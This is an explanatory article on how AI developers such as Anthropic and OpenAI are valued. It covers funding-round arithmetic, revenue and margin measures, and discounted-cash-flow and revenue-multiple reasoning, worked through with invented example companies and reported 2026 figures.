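# How AI companies are valued: expected future profits and the funding rounds that price them

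## What a company valuation is

A company valuation is an estimate of what a whole company is worth. People usually calculate it by multiplying the price per share in a recent sale of some of the company's shares by the total number of shares. Companies that develop large AI models now have some of the highest valuations in the world.

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic (2026), the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, announced that investors had put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Its run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $47 billion earlier that month. At that rate, a buyer of the whole company would need about twenty years to recover the price, even if the company had no expenses. Anthropic in fact lost $42 billion in 2025, more than the year before, as Tangermann reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026).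 The buyers included experienced investors such as Sequoia Capital, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price. Knowing exactly what they bought helps explain why they might accept such a price.

### Shares, private companies and public ones

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Someone with 1% of the shares owns 1% of the company and usually has 1% of the votes. They also have a claim to 1% of any cash the company pays its owners after paying its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes.

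A private company sells its shares only to buyers it accepts, mostly investment funds, other companies and its own staff, and it can keep its accounts largely confidential. A public, or listed, company has shares that anyone with a brokerage account can buy on a stock exchange, and US rules require it to publish its accounts every quarter. A private company becomes public through an initial public offering (IPO), in which it sells shares to the general public for the first time. It must first publish a prospectus, a document that describes its finances and risks. In the United States, the prospectus is part of a filing called the S-1, and a company may send a confidential draft to the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, months before making the filing public.

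Until then, a company that needs large sums from investors usually holds a funding round, in which it sells newly issued shares to a group of investors at one agreed price. Companies tend to label their rounds by letter, and Anthropic's May 2026 round was its Series H. Because the shares are new, the money goes to the company and not to its existing owners. The investors normally receive preferred shares, which carry extra rights, such as being paid first if the company is sold or wound up. Founders and staff mostly hold ordinary shares, called common shares.

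### How a round produces a valuation

Larch, an invented company, sells an AI coding assistant. Its founders, staff and earlier investors hold 80 million shares, and it has promised employees options to buy 10 million more. A company's fully diluted share count includes its existing shares and all those that could be issued through options, stock awards and convertible securities, so Larch's is 90 million. A group of investors agrees to buy 10 million new shares at $10 each, so Larch receives $100 million.

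The pre-money valuation is the agreed share price times the number of shares before the sale. For Larch, that is $10 times 90 million shares, or $900 million. The post-money valuation uses the number of shares after the sale, so it is $10 times 100 million shares, or $1 billion. It is higher by exactly the $100 million raised, because Larch now has that cash in addition to everything it owned before. The investors hold 10 million of the 100 million shares, or 10%. Dividing the money raised by the post-money valuation gives the same percentage, as it does in any round where the investors buy only new shares.

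A founder with 45 million Larch shares owned half the company before the round and owns 45% after it. At the round's price, her shares are worth $450 million both before and after, because the company's new cash offsets her smaller percentage. After many rounds, the founders' percentage can be small. When Anthropic was about to go public, each of its seven founders held between 3.6% and 3.7% of its voting common shares, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026).

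The May round works the same way:

- post-money valuation: $965 billion
- new money: $65 billion
- pre-money valuation: $965 billion − $65 billion = $900 billion
- the buyers' stake: $65 billion ÷ $965 billion = 6.7%

Dividing by the pre-money figure is an easy mistake, and it gives 7.2%, which is too high.

Investors paid $65 billion for 6.7% of Anthropic, which gave it a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Large cloud companies, including Amazon, had committed $15 billion of the $65 billion earlier. The other $900 billion of the valuation comes from applying the investors' price to the 93.3% of the company that they did not buy. If the same investors had insisted on 7.5% for their $65 billion, the valuation would have been about $867 billion, almost $100 billion lower, even though Anthropic would have had the same cash and staff.

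Quartz compared Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May with its $380 billion valuation in February. Of the $585 billion difference, $65 billion is cash from the new investors. Comparing February's post-money valuation of $380 billion with May's pre-money valuation of $900 billion better shows the gain for existing shareholders. By that measure, the valuation rose to about 2.4 times its February level in three months, and the price per share rose slightly less if Anthropic granted new stock awards to staff in the meantime.

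The share count can matter as much as the price. Anthropic's shares closed at $97 on their first day of trading in November, and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) valued the company at $1.3 trillion, which implies about 13.4 billion shares. Earlier that day the price had reached $114.99, and *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News) gave a value of more than $2 trillion, which implies at least 17.4 billion shares. The price difference explains only part of the gap, because 13.4 billion shares at $114.99 come to about $1.5 trillion. The larger figure probably includes options, stock awards and the like, and the smaller one probably counts only shares already issued.

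### Who owns the main AI developers

By December 2026 only one of the large specialist AI companies had a stock market price of its own.

- Anthropic has been listed on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026, and its shares closed at $91.88 on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is private, though it announced in June that it had submitted a draft S-1, and it plans to list in 2027.
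- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, belongs to SpaceX, the rocket and satellite business, which listed in June at a valuation of $1.75 trillion.
- Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is a division of Alphabet, Google's listed parent company.
- Meta's AI unit, which develops the Muse models, is part of Meta, the listed owner of Facebook and Instagram.
- Safe Superintelligence, a research company that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in 2024, is private and has no revenue.
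- Mistral, a French developer, is private, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a round in September 2025 that valued it at €11.7 billion.

xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's unit have no separate price. An Alphabet share includes a small piece of Google DeepMind along with pieces of a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud business, and nobody can buy the DeepMind piece alone. Analysts can guess how much of Alphabet's value comes from its AI research, but there is no sale to check the guess against. The same problem applies to SpaceX, which Tangermann says is hard to compare directly with Anthropic because it already had a successful launch business when it listed.

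OpenAI announced its confidential draft IPO filing because it expected the news to leak, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The public still has no OpenAI prospectus, so the company's price comes from funding rounds. In March 2026 it closed a $122 billion round at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. By the arithmetic above, its pre-money valuation was $730 billion and the buyers got a 14.3% stake.

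A newer round has since replaced that price. In October, *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that OpenAI was about to raise up to $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, led by Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that investors wired the first $11 billion on 6 November, and *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the total had reached $15 billion by 12 November. If $1.25 trillion is the pre-money figure, OpenAI was worth $1.265 trillion after the $15 billion, and the new investors held about 1.2% of it.

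The November reports omit the word "pre-money". The omission hardly matters for a sale this small, since it shifts the valuation by about 1%. It would have mattered a lot in March, when a reader who mistook the $852 billion post-money valuation for a pre-money one would have added the $122 billion a second time and got $974 billion.

Safe Superintelligence is the most extreme case because it has no sales on which to base a price. Investors valued it at $5 billion in September 2024, three months after its founding, and at about $30 billion in 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (*Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？*, 2026). LinkedIn listed 33 employees at the company. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia took a stake in the lab, which had no product. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) called the stake substantial, and press reports put the investment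 at $5 billion. The companies did not disclose the terms, so the size of the stake and the valuation it implies remain unknown.

### Revenue, profit and cash

Investors in a company with little or no profit are paying for profits they expect later. "Profit" can mean several things, and Larch's 2025 accounts include an example of each.

| Larch in 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Direct cost of serving customers, mainly computing | −45 |
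| Gross profit | 55 |
| Training new models | −80 |
| Salaries, sales and offices | −55 |
| Operating profit | −80 |
| Servers bought in late December | −30 |
| Free cash flow | −110 |

Revenue is what customers paid for the year's service, before subtracting any costs. Larch's sales rose throughout 2025, reaching $12.5 million in December. Multiplying that month's sales by twelve gives a run-rate revenue of $150 million, 50% more than its actual 2025 revenue. A run-rate is useful when a company is growing fast, because last year's total is quickly out of date. But it assumes that sales will continue at the level of a single month, which the company chooses.

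Anthropic's prospectus later allowed a comparison of the two measures. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, ABC News reported, an average of about $2.7 billion a month. A run-rate of $47 billion means about $3.9 billion in a month. The figures are consistent because sales were rising steeply through the spring. Quartz noted that Anthropic had given its run-rate as $30 billion only weeks before it gave $47 billion. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). So in May 2026 an investor could accurately have put the company's yearly sales at under $5 billion, using 2025 revenue, or at $47 billion, using the run-rate.

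Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Most of an AI company's direct cost is computing, because every answer a model gives uses processor time, whereas a traditional software firm can serve one more customer for almost nothing. Larch's gross margin is 55%. If it holds, each extra $100 of sales gives Larch $55 towards other costs and profit. A company that spent more on serving its customers than they paid would lose more money the faster it grew.

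Operating profit also subtracts the remaining running costs. Larch has an operating loss of $80 million, and its largest cost at this stage is training models that will earn money in later years, if at all, which is why investors may tolerate the loss. Larch could break even by stopping training, but its customers might then leave for a rival with a better model.

Headlines more often report net profit or net loss, which also includes interest, taxes and one-off items, some of which involve no cash. Suppose Larch had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. If Larch's valuation then rose, the shares it owed would be worth more, and accounting rules could require it to record the increase as a cost. A funding round at a much higher valuation could therefore add $200 million to Larch's net loss without Larch spending any cash.

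Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to what the company spends in an ordinary month. Stan gives the loss for the first nine months of 2026 as $104 billion and attributes much of it to a one-off charge. ABC News took the net loss for the first half of the year, $80.7 billion, as an indication of how much Anthropic was spending.

Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs, taxes and investment, which a company could pay to its owners. Larch paid $30 million for servers in December. Accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years of its use, so the purchase barely reduced Larch's operating profit for 2025, but it reduced free cash flow by the full $30 million. In Larch's first years, free cash flow is well below zero and the funding round covers the shortfall, though the $100 million raised would not quite pay for another year like 2025. Anyone who pays $10 for a Larch share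 is therefore relying on free cash flow from some later year, when sales have grown faster than the bills for training and servers.

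## Value as the present worth of future profits

### From future cash to a price today

Whether $10 is a sensible price for a Larch share depends on how much cash Larch will eventually have for its owners and how much that future cash is worth today. The standard argument in finance starts from the shareholder's claim to part of any cash the company pays out, through dividends, share buybacks, or a sale of the whole business.

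Some shares carry votes but no claim to the company's cash. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class T shares, through which a trust elects most of the board, and a single Class F share, which gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote. Neither class has economic rights, and Anthropic did not offer either to the public. Public investors bought Class A shares, which carry a claim to the company's cash.

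Cash that comes later is worth less than cash now, because cash now can earn a return. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the yield on US government bonds at about 5% in late October. At that rate, $100 becomes $105 in a year. A certain payment of $100 next year is therefore worth about $95 today, because $95 in bonds would grow to about the same amount.

Risky cash is worth even less. Most people would take a certain $100 over a coin toss for $200 or nothing, although the toss also pays $100 on average. Investors in a company that may fail therefore want a higher average return than a government bond pays. The yearly return they require is the discount rate, and for a company like Anthropic it might be 10%, 12% or 15%.

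A share is therefore worth the cash its owner can expect, with each payment marked down for its delay and risk. "Expect" means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood, including those in which the company fails and pays nothing. This also depends on investors being able to act on a wrong price. If a share sells for less than this value, buyers earn more than they require and bid the price up, and if it sells for more, holders do better by selling. This pressure is weaker for private companies because few people can trade their shares.

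One objection to valuing a company by its future profits is that many shareholders never expect a dividend. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, has a section titled "There Will Be No Dividends". Most people who buy such a share plan to sell it, and the sale price seems to matter far more to them than any payment from the company.

But the next buyer's price needs a justification too. Someone who pays $10 for a Larch share, requires 12% a year and plans to sell after one year must expect to get $11.20. The person who pays $11.20 must expect $12.54 a year later. If Larch eventually pays cash to its owners, the last buyer can base a price on that cash, and every earlier price follows from it by discounting. If Larch never pays anything, each buyer is relying only on a later buyer, and the price has to rise by 12% a year forever, to $31 after ten years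 and about $2,890 after fifty. At that rate, a $965 billion company that never paid its owners anything would have to be worth $29 trillion after thirty years.

People do sometimes buy on those terms, and prices can rise for years while they do. The argument is about what a share is worth to someone who does not rely on finding such buyers. It also holds when shareholders wait years to be paid. Alphabet listed in 2004 and paid its first dividend in 2024, after using its cash to build a business that could pay far more.

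The argument is weaker where it assumes that a company will try to earn as much as it can for its shareholders. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A buyer should forecast the cash that such a company will pay its shareholders, which may be less than the most it could pay.

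### The two formulas

The present value of a future payment is what it is worth today. For a payment C that arrives in t years, at a discount rate r:

present value = C / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 12% a year, $100 received in one year is worth $89.29 today, and $100 received in ten years is worth $32.20. A company's value is the sum of the present values of its free cash flow in every future year, plus any cash it already holds.

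Nobody can forecast every future year separately, so analysts forecast for perhaps five or ten years and then assume that free cash flow grows at a steady rate g for ever. The terminal value is the value, at the end of the forecast, of everything after it. If FCF is the free cash flow in the forecast's last year:

terminal value = FCF × (1 + g) / (r − g)

The formula is the sum of an infinite series. The first payment after the forecast is FCF × (1 + g). It arrives a year after the forecast ends, so its value at the end of the forecast is FCF × (1 + g) / (1 + r). Each later payment is larger by a factor of (1 + g) and discounted by another factor of (1 + r), so each term is the previous one multiplied by (1 + g) / (1 + r). When g is below r, the terms shrink and the series adds up to the formula above. When g equals or exceeds r, the sum grows without limit and the formula does not apply.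 This limit matters little, because a company that grew faster than the economy forever would end up larger than the economy. Analysts therefore usually set g at a few percent.

With a discount rate of 12% and long-term growth of 3%, the terminal value is 1.03 / 0.09, or 11.4 times free cash flow in the final forecast year. With the same growth, the multiple is 14.7 at a discount rate of 10% and 8.6 at 15%.

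### A company that loses money for four years

A buyer looking at Larch at the start of 2026 might forecast that it will lose $110 million of cash in 2026, as it did in 2025, then lose smaller amounts until 2029, then generate $160 million of free cash flow in 2030, growing 3% a year after that. The buyer requires a return of 12% a year and, for simplicity, treats each year's cash as arriving on the last day of the year.

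| Year | Free cash flow ($ million) | Divide by | Present value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −110 | 1.12 | −98 |
| 2027 | −90 | 1.25 | −72 |
| 2028 | −60 | 1.40 | −43 |
| 2029 | −25 | 1.57 | −16 |
| 2030 | 160 | 1.76 | 91 |
| After 2030 (terminal value) | 1,831 | 1.76 | 1,039 |
| Total | | | 901 |

On this forecast, Larch's business is worth about $900 million. Adding the $100 million from its funding round makes the company worth about $1 billion, or $10 a share. It has not yet earned anything. Its forecast losses total $285 million, so it will need to raise another $185 million by 2029 beyond the $100 million it already has. The table already subtracts these losses from the value of the business.

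More than all of Larch's value comes from the years after 2030, because the company loses money overall in the five years before then. The valuation is therefore sensitive to guesses about a distant period. Larch's business is worth $545 million if buyers require a 15% annual return and $1.32 billion if they require 10%. If free cash flow in 2030 is $80 million, half the original assumption, and everything else stays the same, the value falls by nearly two-thirds to $336 million, because the early losses do not shrink.

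### The profits behind a price of $965 billion

Forecasting Anthropic's cash flow year by year would take dozens of guesses. A reverse calculation takes fewer because it starts with the price and solves for the profits that would justify it. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note for the private-market data company PitchBook, did this in June 2026 for the $965 billion valuation that investors had agreed to in May. Assuming a 12% discount rate and 3% growth after 2030, Rolfes concluded that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030.

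If buyers at a $965 billion valuation receive nothing for four years and require a 12% annual return, the company must be worth $965 billion × 1.12^4, or $1,518 billion, in 2030. At these rates, a terminal value is 11.44 times the last year's free cash flow, so that cash flow must be about $133 billion ($1,518 billion ÷ 11.44). The bottom of the published range is a little too low to justify the price, since $120 billion of cash flow supports a value of only about $873 billion.

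Rolfes then estimated the revenue needed to produce the 2030 cash flow. A mature company with a gross margin of 40% to 50% might keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, after salaries, taxes and equipment. On that assumption, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. It expected a run-rate of $50 billion by the end of June, so its sales would have to grow by 62% to 73% a year for four years. That is far slower than its growth so far, but Rolfes knew of no software company that had kept up such a pace from so large a base.

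Nvidia earned $120.1 billion in net income on $215.9 billion in revenue in its last full financial year (Gerut, 2026). Investors who valued Anthropic at $965 billion were therefore counting on it to produce as much cash in 2030 as Nvidia recently earned in a year. Nvidia keeps 56 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, so Anthropic, keeping 30 to 35 cents, would need much larger sales than Nvidia's to match it.

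Much of the answer depends on the discount rate, which nobody can observe directly. Redoing the four-year calculation at other rates, with 3% growth afterwards, gives:

| Discount rate | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed, at 30–35% cash margins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $96 billion | $274–320 billion |
| 12% | $133 billion | $379–442 billion |
| 15% | $197 billion | $562–655 billion |

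Raising the discount rate from 10% to 15% doubles the cash Anthropic has to earn to justify the same valuation, because a higher rate lowers both the present value of each future payment and the terminal multiple.

The calculation is deliberately simple and leaves out both the money Anthropic already had and its cash flows before 2030. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion after the May round. Counting that money lowers the 2030 requirement from $133 billion to about $116 billion. But if Anthropic spent $50 billion a year more than it took in from 2027 to 2029, the present value of those shortfalls would be $120 billion, which would raise the requirement back to about $133 billion.

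Issuing new shares can also reduce an investor's return. Selling shares at a fair price does not harm existing owners, because the company gets cash in return, but granting shares to staff brings in no cash. If such grants raised Anthropic's share count by 10% before 2030, someone who invested in May would own a smaller part of the company, and Anthropic would need $146 billion of free cash flow instead of $133 billion to give that investor the same return.

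The largest omission is fast growth after 2030. Rolfes acknowledged that ending it then was a conservative convention. A company whose sales had just risen by more than 60% a year would be unlikely to slow to 3% immediately. If free cash flow instead grew by 20% a year from 2031 to 2035 and by 3% after that, the $965 billion price would need about $68 billion of free cash flow in 2030, about half the original $133 billion. Anyone who thinks the original figure is impossible can still defend the price this way, but more of the value would then come from cash flows further in the future.

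### Gross margin and the range of outcomes

Rolfes also ran the calculation forwards, with different assumptions about 2030.

| Case | Gross margin | Free cash flow as share of revenue | 2030 revenue | 2030 free cash flow | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Under 35% | 15–20% | $150–200 billion | $25–40 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | 30–35% | $250–350 billion | $75–120 billion | $550–875 billion |
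| Bull | 55% or more | 40–45% | $400–500 billion | $160–225 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

Even the base case is 9% to 43% below the price investors paid in May, and the bear case is 70% to 81% below it. Rolfes thought the value could fall under $150 billion if gross margin were low and there were no savings elsewhere.

Gross margin has this much influence because it caps the cash margin, so a company with a gross margin of 35% cannot keep more than 35 cents of each dollar of revenue for its owners. But lower revenue also contributes to the fall from the base case to the bear case. At the midpoints, the base case is worth about $709 billion. Cutting only the cash margin, from 32.5% to 17.5%, lowers the value to $382 billion, and also cutting revenue, from $300 billion to $175 billion, lowers it to $223 billion. Roughly two-thirds of the fall therefore comes from the lower margin and a third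 from lower revenue.

In June nobody outside Anthropic knew its gross margin. Rolfes estimated margins of 29% and 44% for the first two quarters of 2026, based on reports that the company had spent 71 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. Anthropic's prospectus and its November amendment later provided actual results for the same calculation.

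| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Cost per dollar of revenue | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 71 cents | 29% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | 52% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | 42% |

The second quarter beat the forecast by eight cents on the dollar. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who publishes his own company valuations, noted the same improvement in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), where he wrote that computing costs had fallen from more than 250% of revenue to 48%.

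The third quarter reversed part of that improvement. In a June note, Rolfes had called that quarter the real test, because in July Anthropic would start paying SpaceX the full $1.25 billion a month for its Colossus data centre, after some discounted months. Rolfes warned that if the cost per dollar rose again, the second quarter would look like an accident of timing, and it did rise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic mainly blamed computing it had bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Sacra, a private-company research firm, put the amount of short-term computing at $5 billion. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million from revenue between the two quarters.

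A margin of 42% is still within the 40% to 50% range that the $965 billion price required, but near the bottom. If the difference of ten cents per dollar of revenue between the second and third quarters lasted, it would be $40 billion of pre-tax cash flow on $400 billion of revenue in 2030. At a 12% discount rate and 3% annual growth, that is worth about $290 billion today.

None of these percentages is strictly a gross margin because, as Sacra pointed out, the computing figure covers training as well as answering customers' requests. Larch's accounts put training below the gross profit line. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave the cost of serving customers alone as $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion, which would make the gross margin about 85%. Kahn also gave $9.7 billion for research computing and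 infrastructure. That is more than the roughly $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on all computing in that half-year, so it probably includes other research costs, such as pay.

Rolfes's cases include training costs, so comparing them with an 85% margin that excludes those costs would misleadingly put Anthropic far above the bull case's threshold. If Anthropic must keep training new models to keep its customers, that spending reduces the cash available to shareholders just as the cost of answering questions does. Training costs would matter less only if they grew much more slowly than revenue.

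### Computing commitments

Anthropic's free cash flow has so far looked better than its operating results. The company had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Yet by Tully's account, its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash and it spent only $482 million on equipment, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, or 21% of revenue. Part of the difference is pay in shares, which counts as a cost but uses no cash.

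The equipment figure is so low because Anthropic rents data centres from other companies, and most of the rent is for future years. Damodaran observed that neither the cash flow statement nor the balance sheet yet showed much investment in computing, although Anthropic disclosed hundreds of billions of dollars in future obligations.

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments came to about $895.4 billion by the November amendment, most of it for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside that total. Smaller figures have a narrower scope. Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Tully counted $630 billion across seven contracts and found that Anthropic could not cancel $441 billion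 of it, or 70%, even if it never used the capacity.

These contracts lower free cash flow as the payments come due, and how much harm that does depends on sales. The contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for seven to ten years (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*). If the whole $895 billion were spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be about $90 billion a year. That would be 22% of sales at $400 billion of revenue, and Anthropic would have to buy much more computing to serve so many customers. At $150 billion, the bottom of the bear case, the same payments would take 60% of sales. At the third quarter's pace of about $68 billion a year, they would exceed revenue by $22 billion, before payroll.

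Customers have made no comparable commitments. About $13.1 billion of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, Kahn reported, and many can cut back or leave with little notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver. According to the prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the company's own commitments.

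Anthropic has a good reason to accept that risk. Short-term computing pushed costs up in the third quarter, and the company expects long-term capacity to replace it at a lower price. So the long-term contracts that would ruin its margins if demand stalled should improve them if demand keeps growing. This wider range of outcomes is a reason for investors to require a higher return. Damodaran noted that Anthropic's credit rating was BB+, one step below the grades that lenders regard as safe. But the company had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, which would cover about 20 months of payments at $90 billion a year.

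### What the companies themselves project

Anthropic forecasts more revenue in 2028 than its May price required. *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people who knew the company's finances as saying it was projecting $190 billion to $200 billion for that year. The growth that the May price required, 62% to 73% a year from $50 billion, would bring revenue to only $131 billion to $150 billion by then. If Anthropic hit its projection, it would need to grow by 33% to 52% a year in 2029 and 2030 to reach $345 billion to $450 billion.

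Anthropic's forecasts have been wrong in both directions before. According to Galileo Research (2026), a memo based on the Wall Street Journal's report of leaked financial documents, Anthropic expected to become profitable in 2028 or 2029. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, though Nolan traced $2 billion of the third quarter's costs to a donation-matching programme for staff that used no cash.

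OpenAI told investors early in 2026 to expect about $280 billion of revenue in 2030 and positive free cash flow from 2029. Galileo Research expected positive free cash flow only after 2030 and projected OpenAI's 2028 training costs at $121 billion, about four times Anthropic's expected peak. OpenAI has no public prospectus, so outsiders can't check which forecast it now uses.

OpenAI's funding prices look demanding against either one. With a 12% discount rate, a four-year wait and 3% growth afterwards, OpenAI would need about $117 billion of free cash flow in 2030, or 42% of its projected revenue, to justify the March price of $852 billion. To justify the price of about $1.265 trillion after the November sale, it would need $174 billion, or 62%, which is a larger share of sales than Nvidia keeps. If cash flow kept growing by 20% a year until 2035, the November price would require $89 billion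 in 2030, or 32% of revenue, which is similar to the margin Rolfes expects of a mature AI company. Buyers in November must therefore have been relying on growth well into the 2030s, on more revenue than OpenAI had projected, or on a return below 12%. If OpenAI will have no free cash flow until after 2030, they are relying on more than one of these.

### Valuations that reach other figures

Two days after Anthropic published its prospectus, Damodaran valued the company at $1.48 trillion. He assumed revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of just over 27%, according to *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet 金融界. His forecast for 2036 revenue ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best.

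Damodaran's $1.48 trillion valuation differs from PitchBook's base case of $550 billion to $875 billion mostly because of assumptions about the 2030s. Revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, growing by 3% a year, would reach only $412 billion to $537 billion in 2036, about half of what Damodaran expects. Higher revenue doesn't explain the whole difference, though. A 27% margin on $1 trillion of revenue is $270 billion, or roughly $200 billion after tax. At PitchBook's 12% discount rate and 3% growth rate, the years after 2036 are worth about $750 billion today. The other half of the $1.48 trillion has to come from profits through 2036, the cash Anthropic already holds, or a lower discount rate.

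Sceptics have used the same kind of arithmetic. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* that New Constructs, an investment research firm, had calculated that Anthropic might be worth only $144 billion, and that a $2 trillion price would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035. Chan Ahn, in a calculation carried by the broker Webull, also started from $2 trillion, the price many investors expected before the listing. Ahn found that Anthropic would need $725 billion of revenue in 2036 at a 10% discount rate and a 25% cash margin, or $950 billion if the discount rate were 13%.

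Both of Ahn's answers assume that the company will be worth 25 times its free cash flow in 2036. In the terminal value formula, a multiple of 25 implies growth of 5.8% a year forever at a 10% discount rate, and 8.7% at 13%. No company can grow by 8.7% a year indefinitely, so $950 billion is too low an estimate of the revenue needed. With 3% growth, the multiple at 13% would be about 10, and the company would need far more revenue.

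Cape Fear Advisors started from a price of $2 trillion and calculated the buyer's yearly return, assuming that after 2027 Anthropic would grow as fast as Alphabet did in its best ten years from a similar size. If the slowdown of the third quarter of 2026 continued, revenue in 2027 would be about $82 billion and the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than a government bond pays. If revenue in 2027 reached $193 billion, the return would be 11.4% to 13.9%. Buyers in the stock market could pay less, and at the first day's close of about $1.3 trillion, the same profits would bring them a higher return.

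Some finance scholars doubt that this kind of valuation is worth doing for a company like Anthropic. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, accepts that forecasts can help the buyer of a private business set a maximum price, because the buyer has a plan for the business and can later check the results against it. But Phalippou suspects that nobody can forecast even five years ahead for Anthropic, whose main product did not exist in its present form a few years ago, and jokes that the choice between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion probably comes down to whether the analyst assumed 3% or 3.5% growth forever.

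That criticism overstates how sensitive the formula is to growth. At a 12% discount rate, raising the long-term growth rate g from 3% to 3.5% increases the terminal value by about 6%, far less than 50%. The objection to the inputs is much stronger. Damodaran's best case for 2036 revenue is seven and a half times his worst case, and six quarters of fast growth give an analyst little evidence for narrowing that range.

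## Why valuations are many times revenue

Investors usually compare AI companies by the revenue multiple, which is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. In May 2026 Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion and its run-rate revenue was $47 billion, so its multiple was 20.5. Every multiple implies a forecast of growth and profit, and the present-value formula shows which forecasts are consistent with it.

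### Deriving the multiple

A company whose free cash flow grows at a steady rate g is worth FCF × (1 + g) / (r − g), where r is the discount rate. Let m be its cash margin, the share of revenue it keeps as free cash flow. Then FCF equals m times revenue, and dividing the value by revenue gives:

revenue multiple = m × (1 + g) / (r − g)

With a cash margin of 30%, a discount rate of 12% and growth of 3%, a company is worth 3.4 times its revenue. Even a company that kept every dollar of its sales would be worth only 11.4 times revenue at those rates. A multiple of 20 therefore requires a period of much faster growth.

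Suppose revenue grows at a fast rate h for n years, during which the company has no free cash flow, and at g after that. Revenue after n years is (1 + h)^n times today's, and the company is then worth the steady multiple of that larger revenue. Discounting that value back n years gives:

revenue multiple = [(1 + h) / (1 + r)]^n × m × (1 + g) / (r − g)

Growth of 70% a year for four years, with the same margin and rates as before, gives a multiple of 18.2. Changing one assumption at a time has these effects:

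| Change | Multiple |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2 |
| Fast growth of 50% a year | 11.0 |
| Fast growth of 100% a year | 34.9 |
| Fast growth for six years | 42.0 |
| Cash margin of 15% | 9.1 |
| Discount rate of 10% | 25.2 |
| Discount rate of 15% | 12.3 |

Halving the margin halves the multiple, while two more years of fast growth more than double it. Two investors who agree about next year can therefore disagree widely about the price if they expect the growth to last for different lengths of time. The formula also leaves out the cost of growth, so it overstates the value of a company that spends heavily to win customers, as Larch does.

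### Two companies with the same revenue

Alder, another invented company, runs office canteens. In 2025 it had revenue of $100 million, the same as Larch. Alder generated $5 million of free cash flow that year, while Larch lost $110 million of cash. If Alder grows by 3% a year and its buyers require a 12% return, it is worth $57 million, or 0.57 times revenue. Under the forecast in the previous section, Larch's business is worth $901 million, or 9 times revenue.

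Loss-making Larch is worth about 16 times as much as profitable Alder, mostly because buyers expect Larch to have a higher margin later. Alder must pay for food and staff for every extra meal, so it will probably never keep much more than 5% of its sales. If it could keep 30%, it would be worth 3.4 times revenue. Growth accounts for the rest of the gap. At a 30% margin, Larch's forecast of $160 million of free cash flow in 2030 implies revenue of about $533 million, which requires growth of 40% a year.

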